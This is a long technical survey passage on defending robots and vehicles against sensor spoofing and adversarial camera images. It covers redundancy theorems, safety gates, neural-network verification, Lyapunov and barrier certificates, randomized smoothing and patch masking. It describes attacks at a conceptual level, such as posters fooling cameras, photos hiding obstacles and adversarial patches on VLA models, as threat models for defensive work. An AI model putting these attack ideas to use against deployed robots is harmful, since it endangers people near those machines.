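Real sensors are noisy, so two intact ones almost never agree exactly. Mishra and colleagues consider three sensors, one of them corrupted. Without noise, a majority vote gives the exact state, but with noise, any disagreement could be due to the noise alone. Their method looks for a pair of sensors whose readings stay consistent, over a long enough period, with the estimate computed from that pair. They also prove a lower bound on the error. An attacker can make the most accurate sensors output only zeros, and then even someone who knew which sensors were corrupted could do no better than the remaining sensors allow.

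For the cart, a simple calculation is enough if the noise has a known limit. Suppose each intact sensor reads within 0.1 m of the true distance. The median of the three readings can't lie outside the range of the two intact ones, so it is also within 0.1 m of the true distance, whatever the attacker does to the third. A cart that brakes when the median falls to 1.1 m therefore never hits the obstacle.

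The guarantee now assumes that the attacker can reach only one of the three sensors, instead of assuming a limit on how far tampering can shift a reading. The new assumption is often easier to justify, but the number of devices can be misleading. If three cameras face the same way, one poster can fool them all, so they count as one sensor against that attack.

A poster also makes it harder to assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed. Fawzi and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that gaining control of a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. But when a robot turns, a poster on the wall can pass from one camera's view to the next within a second or two, so a cautious designer would count as corrupted every camera that might see the poster.

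Robot arms and steered vehicles are nonlinear. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, show that staying observable after losing any 2k sensors is still enough to recover the state exactly, provided that the intact sensors are noise-free and the designer knows the dynamics. The attack that swaps two groups of sensors doesn't rely on linearity either, because it works wherever two states produce the same readings in the remaining sensors.

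Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, extend the theorem to attackers who also falsify the commands sent to motors, which requires a stronger form of observability. They also note that the estimation problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. If five of 20 sensors may be corrupted, for example, checking the condition directly means testing 184,756 combinations. Computation is probably not the main obstacle for most robots, because they have few independent sensors.

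### The price of similar observations

The counting theorem is about whether a robot can recover its state exactly. In practice, sensor readings often differ somewhat between safe and dangerous situations, but not reliably. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for such cases. It also establishes when a safeguard's guarantee still holds after the learned controller behind it is replaced.

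They study a gate, a program that uses sensor readings to decide which proposed actions may reach the motors. An action is viable in a given state if it keeps the robot safe and leaves a backup controller able to take over. The same action can be viable in one state, x, but not in another, x′. For the cart moving at 2 m/s, rolling on for another half a second is viable with 3 m left, since 2 m remain afterwards, but not with 1 m left.

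The theorem relates three numbers:

- α, the false-admission risk, is the chance that the gate admits a non-viable action when the state is x′.
- β, the lost usefulness, is the chance that the gate refuses the viable action when the state is x.
- δ is the total variation distance between the gate's observations in the two states. (It is unrelated to the δ in statistical claims.)

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event the gate could observe:

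δ = max over S of | P(S) − P′(S) |

P gives the probabilities of observations in x, P′ gives those in x′, and S can be any set of possible observations. If the gate's only input is a warning light that comes on 40 per cent of the time in x and 70 per cent in x′, then δ = 0.3. δ ranges from 0, when observations carry no information about which state is real, to 1, when they always identify it.

Wan and colleagues prove that

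α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In state x, the gate admits the action with probability at least 1 − β. Changing the state from x to x′ changes the probability of any event by at most δ, so the gate still admits the action in x′ with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Admitting the action in x′ is a mistake, so α is at least 1 − β − δ, and rearranging gives the theorem.

If a designer wants a false-admission risk of at most one in a thousand, the theorem sets a minimum on how often the gate will refuse the action even when the action is safe.

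| δ | Minimum share of safe cases refused, in per cent |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9 |
| 0.5 | 49.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 |

Taking more readings raises δ if random noise is the only problem. For T independent readings with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and two states that differ by g in the measured quantity, Wan and colleagues' bound becomes δ ≤ g√T / 2σ. If the cart waits 0.05 seconds before braking, it needs 1.1 m to stop instead of 1 m, so g = 0.1 m. With σ = 0.5 m, a single reading gives δ ≤ 0.1, so α + β must be at least 0.9. With 25 readings, taken before the cart has moved much, α + β must still be at least 0.5.

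Extra readings may not help at all against an attacker. The proof uses only the two sets of probabilities, so P′ can also describe the cart at 1 m with an attack in progress. If the attacker makes every reading look as it would at 3 m, δ stays at zero no matter how many readings the cart takes.

However, the theorem doesn't explain most of the failures in the patch experiments. An image with an adversarial patch looks very different from an ordinary scene, and the rest of the image still shows where the bottle and the pot are. δ is therefore close to 1, and a gate could in principle be both safe and useful. OpenVLA failed because of how its network processes images, even though most of the information it needed was still there. By contrast, if an attacker hid an obstacle behind a life-size photograph of an empty corridor, the camera images would be ambiguous, and better training on the same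 images would not resolve the ambiguity.

### Ways out

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to keep a robot safe without determining which of several possible states it is in. A designer can rule out the dangerous state in advance, allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings, or hand control to a fallback. Adding independent sensors reduces the uncertainty about the state.

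The cart shows how a design can rule out a state. It starts at least 3 m from the obstacle and never exceeds 2 m/s, so after one second it is still at least 1 m away. A timer that applies the brakes after one second keeps the cart safe even if an attacker controls every sensor, because the timer doesn't use them. The drawback is that a cart that starts 10 m away stops at least 7 m short of the obstacle. A fence around a factory arm likewise keeps people out of reach whatever the arm's cameras show.

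A less wasteful approach is to choose an action that is safe in every state that remains possible. With readings of 1 m and 3 m, the cart can brake, which is safe at either distance. The program in Tan, Ong and colleagues' 2024 paper computes the states that fit the readings of each possible set of intact sensors. It then picks the action closest to the controller's proposal among those that are safe in all of these states. In a simulation of a vehicle with three of its eight sensors corrupted, the program found four possible states and could not determine which was real, but it kept the vehicle inside its permitted area. GUARDIAN, a 2026 safety filter for systems whose perception networks are under attack, also allows for errors in the estimated state.

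Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested the approach on a real drone that had to stay inside a 6 m square. To allow for noise, the filter treats each possible state as a small region and chooses an action that is safe throughout every region. The drone's controller received two copies of its position and speed, and the team corrupted one position reading by freezing it, scaling it down or shifting it by 1.5 m. The drone left the square with an ordinary safety filter, but the new filter brought it back each time. The test is evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show that a physical attack would leave one copy intact, because the team injected the false values in software and both copies came from the same sensors.

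Sometimes no action is safe in every possible state. For example, a fixed-wing drone can't stop, and if one sensor places a tall ridge to its left and another places it to its right, neither turn is safe in both cases. The filter's guarantee holds only while a suitable action exists. When the filter found none, Tan, Sundar and colleagues' drone switched to a hover command.

A fallback like this helps only if it doesn't depend on the corrupted readings. In the drone tests, the autopilot carried out the hover command using its own estimates, which the attack had not affected. Hovering did not protect the drone in the 2012 satellite-navigation attack.

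An independent sensor helps by raising δ. Suppose the cart gets an ultrasonic sensor that the attacker can't reach, and it warns 99 per cent of the time at 1 m and 1 per cent of the time at 3 m. Then δ is at least 0.98. A gate that relies only on this warning has α = 0.01 and β = 0.01, which is the best the theorem allows if the cart's other readings carry no information. Under the counting theorem, tolerating k corrupted distance sensors requires 2k + 1 distance sensors in total, so each additional sensor the attacker can reach raises the required total by two.

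None of this helps when a robot must act on its sensors and an attacker can set all of them to any value. The attacker can reproduce the readings of a safe state in a dangerous one, so δ is zero and α + β is at least 1. A controller that reliably moves when moving is safe will also move when moving is dangerous, whether it is a VLA or a one-line braking rule. A controller that never moves avoids the danger but is useless. The cart with one camera escapes this result only because its threat model limits the attacker to a shift of 0.5 m. Any guarantee for a robot that relies on its sensors needs a limit on how many sensors an attacker can reach or how far the readings can move, and evidence that the limit holds where the robot works.

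## Mathematical proofs about the controller and its closed loop

Suppose we know that no attack can shift the cart's distance reading by more than 0.5 m. Infinitely many readings lie within that limit, so tests can try only some of them. A proof can cover them all because a neural network is a long formula built from simple operations. In 2026, researchers used such proofs to sort all 10,000 groups of starting states of a simulated, camera-controlled car into those from which it always stops in time and those from which it can crash. But the networks were thousands of times smaller than a VLA, and the proofs relied on a model of the camera.

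### Bounding a network's output

Verifiers construct these proofs. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) defines a verifier as sound if it confirms a property only when the property holds, and complete if it confirms every property that holds. Safety depends on soundness, because a sound verifier never confirms a false property, even if it is incomplete and sometimes fails to confirm a true one.

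A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Let y be the cart's distance reading in metres, and let the braking command be

b = ReLU(2.5 − y) − ReLU(1.5 − y)

where 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Above 2.5 m both neurons output zero and the cart rolls freely. Between 2.5 m and 1.5 m the braking increases steadily, and below 1.5 m it is full.

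The cart needs full braking at every true distance from 0 to 1 m. With a shift of up to 0.5 m, the readings at those distances run from −0.5 m to 1.5 m. The simplest method, the interval method, carries a lowest and a highest value through each layer. The first neuron's output lies between 1 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 2, so the method bounds their difference between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. The difference is actually 1 for every one of these readings. The method's lower bound is too low because it pairs the first neuron's lowest output, which occurs at y = 1.5, with the second neuron's highest output, which occurs at y = −0.5.

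Linear bounds avoid the mistake by keeping y in the formula. Neither ReLU changes its input in this range, so the neurons output 2.5 − y and 1.5 − y. Their difference is exactly 1, which proves the property.

The proof that the cart stops also assumes that it never exceeds 2 m/s, so the network must never output a negative command, which would speed the cart up. For true distances from 0 to 3 m, the readings run from −0.5 m to 3.5 m. Over that range each neuron is sometimes on and sometimes off, so a straight line can only approximate it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the standard approximation. If z lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, then

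αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any α from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, the first neuron's output is at least 1.25 − 0.5y. The second neuron's output is at most 1.75 − 0.5y. Subtracting gives b ≥ −0.5, which is better than the −2 that plain intervals give but still doesn't rule out a negative command.

The next step is to split the range at its midpoint, 1.5 m. In the lower half, b is 1, as before. In the upper half, the second neuron is always off, so b equals the first neuron's output, which can't be negative. Both halves pass, so the proof is complete.

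This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, first searches for a counterexample, then tries a single set of bounds, and then repeatedly splits the undecided pieces. It works backwards from the output to the input, which takes about as long as one gradient computation in training, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor (GPU). If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

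### From one decision to a whole run

The two-neuron proof was easy to extend to the whole run, because full braking from 1 m is always enough. Most controllers need an analysis of many steps. A reachable set contains all the states that a system can get into from given starting states under given disturbances. Forward analysis computes these sets one after another:

Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(h(x, s)), w) : x in Rₜ, s in S, w in W }

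The proof covers the scenes in S and the disturbances in W. If none of the sets contains a collision, the robot is safe up to the last step. Computing the sets exactly is usually infeasible, so the analysis computes larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. This keeps the result sound but can cause false alarms.

The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a simpler cart's controller directly sets its speed to 1 m/s for every metre between the cart and the obstacle. With steps of 0.1 s, a distance d becomes d − 0.1d = 0.9d, so the cart approaches the obstacle but never touches it. If the cart starts between 1 and 2 m away, an interval analysis gives a speed between 1 and 2 m/s, and so a next distance between 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 m and 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 m. The true range is 0.9 to 1.8 m. The analysis includes cases that this controller never allows, such as a cart 1 m away moving at 2 m/s. At each step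 the true range shrinks by 10 per cent while the computed range grows by 10 per cent. By the sixth step the lowest computed distance is below zero, and the analysis can't rule out a collision.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this one-step error. They also describe multi-step error, which comes from dividing the state space into cells and rounding each reachable set up to whole cells. They reduce the one-step error by combining the controller and the physics into one formula, which preserves the link between distance and speed. They reduce the multi-step error by joining several steps into one larger network, so that the analysis rounds less often, but the larger network is harder to analyse.

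Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes the states that lead to it. For the original cart under full braking, these are the states outside the safe set, where d < v²/2a. A program can also combine the two directions by computing the forward set for part of the time period, then working backward from the collision to show that no state in that set can reach it in the time that remains.

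An older approach, *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019), covers unlimited time and lets an attacker disturb observations and states at every step, within a fixed limit. It looks for bounds that keep holding over time. A verifier shows that if the readings stay within one bound, the commands stay within another, and the physics then keeps the readings within the first. On a cart balancing a pole, this did five times better than the traditional method, which uses a single number for how sharply the network can respond. The paper's attack algorithm also found a weakness that exhaustive random simulation had missed.

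### A stand-in for the camera

A proof about a camera-controlled robot needs a formula for h, the step from state and scene to image, and nobody has one for a real street. One shortcut is to let every pixel change by a small amount. But Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so the permitted change would have to be too large to prove anything useful. Splitting the pixel ranges doesn't help either, because halving each range just once in a 32×32 image produces 2¹⁰²⁴ pieces.

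A perception surrogate is a simplified model that stands in for the camera and scene in the proof. It is usually a network g(x, z) that generates an image from the state x and latent variables z, a few extra numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state. Connecting g to the controller produces one larger network that maps state to action. The pixels become internal values of this network, so the verifier can split the state instead of the pixels.

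Katz and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 with a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s, and its state is its sideways distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A network estimates both quantities once a second from a wing camera's image, reduced to 8×16 grey pixels. The steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated p minus 0.44 times the estimated θ. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline.

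Their surrogate was a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. On a 128×128 grid, Cai and colleagues found that the reachable set shrinks towards the centreline and settles there. The original method ended with 661 reachable cells, their one-step method with 383 and their two-step method with 240. Computing time rose from 51 hours for the one-step method to 3,955 hours for the two-step method. The greater precision matters most when the margin is small. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

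Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate should have latent variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so their ranges have to be wide and the verifier considers images that the camera would never produce. The paper's surrogate generates one image per state. On four control tasks, its safety margins had 1.9 to 69 times less uncertainty than a GAN's. But it also leaves out every change in lighting or weather, and any change an attacker makes to the scene, so the tighter bounds are not enough to certify a robot that someone may tamper with.

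Estornell and colleagues compute bounds for every pixel without using learned surrogates. They split the scene into objects and work out how each one moves or turns in the image as the state changes. The bounds are guaranteed to hold if the description of the scene is correct. The method works on simple drawn scenes, such as a pendulum or a two-link arm, where such a description is available.

### The emergency-braking benchmark

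Cai and colleagues also test a harder case, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the car's distance from the vehicle, from 0 to 60 m, and its speed, from 0 to 30 m/s. A grid divides this state space into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32×32 grey image, and another uses that estimate and the true speed to compute a braking command. The surrogate is a GAN with four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01. These variables can take new values at every step.

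They ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell and found crashes from 3,463 cells. Their one-step method could not prove any of the others safe, not even the cell in which the car is 60 m away and almost stationary, because it rounds the car's movement up to whole cells. A car moving at 0.3 m/s covers 1.5 cm in one step, but the analysis then adds the whole neighbouring cell, which is 60 cm wide. The next step starts from that cell and adds another, until the computed set reaches the obstacle. Joining two steps proved 384 cells safe and joining three proved 2,669, which left 3,868 unresolved. Longer sequences needed too much computation to analyse.

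The proof left fewer cells unresolved when the controller made decisions less often. At ten decisions a second, simulations found crashes from slightly more cells, but only 7.4 per cent of the cells remained unresolved. At five decisions a second, only 3.5 per cent did. The car moves further in each step, so the analysis rounds fewer times as the car approaches the obstacle. A designer who needs a proof may therefore be tempted to choose a controller that drives slightly worse.

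*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) resolved every cell of the original version with the same surrogate. It also analysed a version with colour images and a new surrogate.

| Analysis at 20 decisions a second | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues, grey images | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
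| Akinwande and colleagues, grey images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Their procedure starts by searching for crashes, because one crash is enough to show that a cell is unsafe. It then computes forward sets for the remaining cells, and splits a cell into as many as 36 pieces (144 for three difficult cells) if the bounds are too loose. Forward analysis proved 2,208 cells safe, and tighter bounds with splitting added 551. Joining several steps, the method that Cai and colleagues had relied on, added only three, and the researchers don't yet know why. Backward analysis, starting from the last forward set, proved the other 3,774 safe.

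The whole analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours, but the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved safe took less than 10 of those hours, so more computing alone doesn't explain the improvement. The result has a small gap because the researchers calculated the bounds with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim that the bounds are sound against rounding errors.

Crashes start in more than a third of the cells, but most of these crashes are unavoidable. The car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. A rough calculation from the benchmark's constants suggests that about 3,300 cells contain a state from which no controller could stop in time. The network's mistakes probably account for fewer than 200 of the failed cells. A cell counts as failed if even one crash starts in it, so some failed cells also contain safe states.

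The proofs cover only images that the four latent variables can generate. These variables reproduce small differences between ordinary images, and no setting of them puts an adversarial patch on the vehicle ahead, so the 6,536 proofs do not show that the controller is safe against one. A surrogate could include a patch by treating its pixels as extra variables, but a patch of 10×10 grey pixels would add 100 variables to a problem that now has six.

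### Colour images, attention layers and scale

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues built a surrogate with a single latent variable, the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. This makes the guarantee easier to interpret, because a cell that passes is safe in the model at any sun height, even if the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead between two images. The surrogate has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN that Cai and colleagues had used for colour images. It also reproduced unseen images more accurately, scoring 0.82 against the GAN's 0.49 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. All the images came from a driving simulator, and no proof connects the surrogate to a real camera.

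The colour analysis resolved more than 80 per cent of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. It had not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. The researchers estimate that a complete analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, because the last cells are the hardest. Cai and colleagues had earlier spent about as long on an easier colour version with ten decisions a second, and left 7.8 per cent of its cells unresolved.

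To make the colour analysis computationally feasible, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the network that estimates distances from images. The original used attention, which VLAs depend on throughout, while the replacement used only convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the image. They compared three convolutional networks by the number of cells they could prove safe in 10 GPU-hours.

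| Distance-reading network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

For networks of similar size, attention roughly halved the number of cells, because verifiers don't yet have efficient bounds for it. The full-size attention network needed about an hour of computing per cell.

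OpenVLA, the model in many of the patch experiments, has about 7 billion parameters, some 4,000 times as many as that network. A robot arm also has more state variables than a braking car. Dividing each variable's range into 100 intervals produces 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. Cai and colleagues warn that computing time could grow exponentially with the number of variables.

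Better splitting slows this growth. Geng and colleagues use simulations that need little computation to estimate the boundary between starting states that meet the requirement and those that don't. They split an undecided cell at that boundary if the cell crosses it, and otherwise along the variable that most affects the controller's actions. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, this reduced the undecided share of starting states from 21.9 to 8.2 per cent with the same amount of computation. That improvement is much too small to make up for a 4,000-fold difference in network size, so a proof of this kind about a whole VLA is far beyond current methods.

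### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Each proof in the braking benchmark covers at most 11.9 seconds, which is enough for a car that only has to stop. A robot that works all day needs a guarantee without a time limit. Engineers get one by finding a function of the state whose value can change in only one direction under the controller.

A barrier function h is non-negative in a safe region and, under suitable control, never becomes negative. A standard condition that ensures this, in Li and colleagues' formulation, is

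dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0

for some positive α. At the edge of the region, where h = 0, the condition requires that h does not fall, so the state can't cross the edge. Further inside, h may fall, but more slowly as the edge gets closer.

For the cart, h can be d − v²/2a, the distance left over after stopping. Under full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the condition holds. If the cart rolls freely at 2 m/s, h falls by 2 m/s. With α = 4 per second, the condition permits this only while h is at least 0.5 m, so the cart has to start braking by the time it is 1.5 m from the obstacle. The same function can also be used in a filter that blocks unsafe commands while a robot runs.

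A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target, such as a pole standing upright. Li and colleagues require that V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that

V(xₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₖ)

for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about half a per cent of its starting value in 50 steps. The inequality has to hold only in a region that the system can't leave, such as the set where V is below some level ρ.

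Both functions reduce a question about motion over unlimited time to an inequality that a verifier can check at each state separately, so errors don't build up from step to step. Finding the function is the hard part. For the cart, it comes from the formula for stopping distance, but a robot controlled by a neural network usually has no such formula. Failing to find a function doesn't prove that the robot is unsafe.

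### Training the certificate with the controller

Researchers now often use a second neural network as the function and train it together with the controller. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, combine the two kinds of function in one network V, with numbers α > β and ε > 0. (Their α is a level of V, unrelated to the rate in the barrier condition.) Three conditions have to hold:

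- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V(x) ≤ β, each step lowers V by at least ε.

V starts at β or below and only falls, so the robot can't reach an unsafe state, where V would be at least α. V can't drop below c, so it can't keep falling by ε at every step forever, and the robot reaches its goal within (β − c)/ε steps.

Training uses a sample of states and adjusts the parameters of both networks to reduce a penalty for violating any of the three conditions. Satisfying the conditions on the sample doesn't prove that they hold at other states, so a verifier then checks them over the whole state space. If it finds a counterexample, the researchers add that state to the sample and train again. Once the verifier finds no violation anywhere, the network V is a certificate. The proof depends only on this final check, not on how training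 found V.

Most certificates of this kind assume that the robot moves exactly as the model predicts. Wang, Wu and Singh instead require V to fall by ε at every state within a distance δ of the predicted next one. This is easier to check if V changes by at most L per unit of distance, because it is then enough that V falls by ε + Lδ at the predicted state. They trained V to have a small L, or trained it on the worst nearby states an attack algorithm could find. On a pendulum and a simulated docking manoeuvre in two dimensions, the largest δ they could certify was up to 4.6 times as large as with ordinary training. Success rates under strong disturbances were up to 2.4 times as high.

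The disturbance δ acts on the robot's motion, but it can also account for a limited sensor attack. In the two-neuron braking network, shifting the sensor reading by 0.5 m changes the braking command by at most 0.5. Over a tenth of a second, this changes the cart's next speed by at most 0.1 m/s. A certificate that tolerates an error of 0.1 m/s in the next state therefore covers the attack, but only if the attacker can't shift the reading by more than 0.5 m.

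Allowing for disturbances also makes training and checking much harder, because a robust Lyapunov function has to decrease under every admissible disturbance, as *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The systems in this research are still small. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), for example, the solver dReal certified a neural controller that holds a levitated iron ball at a chosen height.

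### The cost of provable training

A controller trained to pass a proof may do its job worse. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, found this on a real wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. A network used 541 lidar measurements to select one of seven movements. The researchers wanted to prove that it would never select forward motion when an object was less than 20 cm ahead. During training, they computed interval bounds over whole sets of measurements with an object that close, and penalised the network if the bounds allowed forward motion. They then tested the robot in seven scenarios, such as passing through a gate or parking in a garage.

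| Proved requirement | Scenarios completed |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 7 of 7 |
| No forward motion if three neighbouring beams measure under 20 cm | 5 of 7 |
| The same if a single beam does | 4 of 7 |
| The same, with a wider range for the other beams | 0 of 7 |

An attacker could craft a lidar signal that made the ordinary network drive the robot forward when a large object was 10 cm away. The provably trained networks were immune to this attack, but the strictest of them could not perform its task at all.

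Some of the loss in performance may come from the interval method. The two-neuron braking network is already correct, yet its interval bounds run from −1 to 3, so this kind of training would penalise and change it. The experiment was also small, with one robot and seven scenarios. The same robot's camera network, which the team trained on adversarial images without any proof, showed a similar pattern. It misclassified two gestures after ordinary training, two after training against tiny pixel changes, and 18 after training against changes twice as large.

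Results from 2026 suggest that making a controller certifiable need not make it perform worse. Wang, Wu and Singh's training improved both the certified bounds and the success rates under strong disturbances, although the tasks were simulated, with few state variables and no camera. Akinwande and colleagues verified the existing controller for the greyscale braking benchmark without special training, but the verification took 1,043 GPU-hours. For colour images, they still had to give up some accuracy. The convolutional network that made the analysis practical has more than twice the average distance error of the full-size attention network, so the car needs a larger safety margin.

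## Certified defences against altered camera images

The proofs about the braking car covered whole runs, but only for small networks and for images that a model of the camera could generate. Certified defences prove less but can protect much larger networks. Most work while the robot runs, proving something about each action it chooses that holds whatever the attacker draws within a stated limit. CertVLA, a defence from August 2026, does this for VLAs. In simulation, one model completed 94 per cent of its tasks under attack with every decision certified. On a real arm, this happened in 3 of 10 trials.

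### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defend a controller that estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They assume that the sensor readings are wrong by at most a known amount. For each action, their defence uses linear bounds like those in the two-neuron proof to compute a lower bound on the estimated reward over all possible true states. It then picks the action with the highest lower bound.

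Suppose the cart's distance reading is 1.5 m and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.5 m, so the true distance is between 1 and 2 m. The network gives a value of 10 to rolling on if the distance is 2 m and −100 if it is 1 m. It gives braking a value of 5 throughout the range. The defence compares the lowest value for each action, −100 for rolling on and 5 for braking, and selects braking. It also certifies that braking is worth at most 5 less than the best action for the true distance, because no action is worth more than 10 anywhere in the range.

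The proof assumes that the network's estimates are correct, so this certificate may not hold if they are wrong. It also concerns reward, which usually mixes safety with speed. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that safety has to be defined on the robot's true state. Their method works out every action that an attacker could induce at each step, simulates the results, and certifies the controller if no branch reaches an unsafe state. The number of branches can grow quickly, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million.

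### Adding noise to the image

Bounds become looser and slower to compute as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs. A program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. If an attacker's change to the image is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies look much as they did before, and the most common answer can't change.

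Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this idea into a widely used certificate in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, then the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, r is 0.58 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, which is larger than r. Changing every pixel of a 224×224 grey image by 0.0025 is a change of size 0.56, which is within r. Smoothing therefore suits faint changes across the whole image better than it suits a printed patch, which makes large changes in a small area.

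A robot gives the attacker a further advantage, because the attacker can watch how it reacts and adapt the next change. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that allows for this. The controller adds fresh noise to each observation. If a run then succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

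Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B is the size of all the attacker's changes over the run, combined in the same way as pixel changes. With p = 0.95, the bound is 74 per cent for B = σ and 36 per cent for B = 2σ. Success can be any yes-or-no property of the run, so defining it as "no collision" would give a statistical safety guarantee. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, likewise certify total reward as well as single actions.

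The weakness is that the attacker's budget, B, covers the entire run. An attacker who makes the same change at each of 100 steps uses ten times as much of the budget as one who makes it once. In the video game Pong, Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for a single round of about 100 steps, but these did not extend to full games.

The noise added in smoothing can also make the controller worse at its job. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing cut the success rate to about 65 per cent when there was no attack. The researchers therefore deployed the unsmoothed controller, which the certificate doesn't cover.

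Averaging causes a different problem when a robot has several good options. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that could pass an obstacle on either side. Averaging "left" and "right" produced a course towards the obstacle. Their method groups similar actions, averages within each group and picks one group at random, in proportion to its size. In 100 simulated flights, the drone crashed 36 times without smoothing, 41 times with an earlier smoothing method and 10 times with the grouped version. The lower crash count is an experimental result, because the guarantee covers only the controller's output at each step.

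### From a road image to a safe speed

A certified answer about an image is more useful if the controller can act on it. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines smoothing with a steering controller. A network classifies the weather or road surface in a camera image. Each class corresponds to a range of tyre grip, which the controller uses to compute its steering and the highest safe speed.

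A car that mistakes sunshine for snow drives too slowly, which is harmless, but the reverse mistake may cause a crash. Yang and colleagues therefore list the safe answers for each class and use smoothing to certify that no small enough change to the image can push the answer outside the list. A separate proof shows that the controller is stable for every grip value in the range it receives. Together, the two proofs cover the path from altered image to steering, provided that the network classifies the unaltered image correctly.

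In a second version, the network estimates grip as a number, and smoothing gives an interval that contains the true value despite the attack. Allowing larger changes to the image widens the interval, so the car drives more slowly and may have to stop if the allowed change is large enough. This is another form of the trade-off between false admissions and lost usefulness.

The tests used recorded and simulated images rather than a moving car. On simulated images, an attack reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 98.6 per cent to zero and raised a measure of steering instability from 0 to 200. Smoothing lowered the instability to 6.4. Some instability probably remained because some of the attacks were stronger than the certificates cover.

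*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) also separates perception from control and passes a few calibrated numbers between them. Its guarantee is still probabilistic because no deterministic proof covers the step from position and orientation to those numbers.

### Hiding the patch

Masking defences are built for patch attacks, in which the attacker can change pixels by any amount but only within a small region. A program can remove the attack by covering that region with a blank square, but it isn't given the patch's location.

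Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this for image classifiers by trying masks all over the image. Masks of side M, placed s pixels apart, cover every possible patch of side P if

P ≤ M − s + 1.

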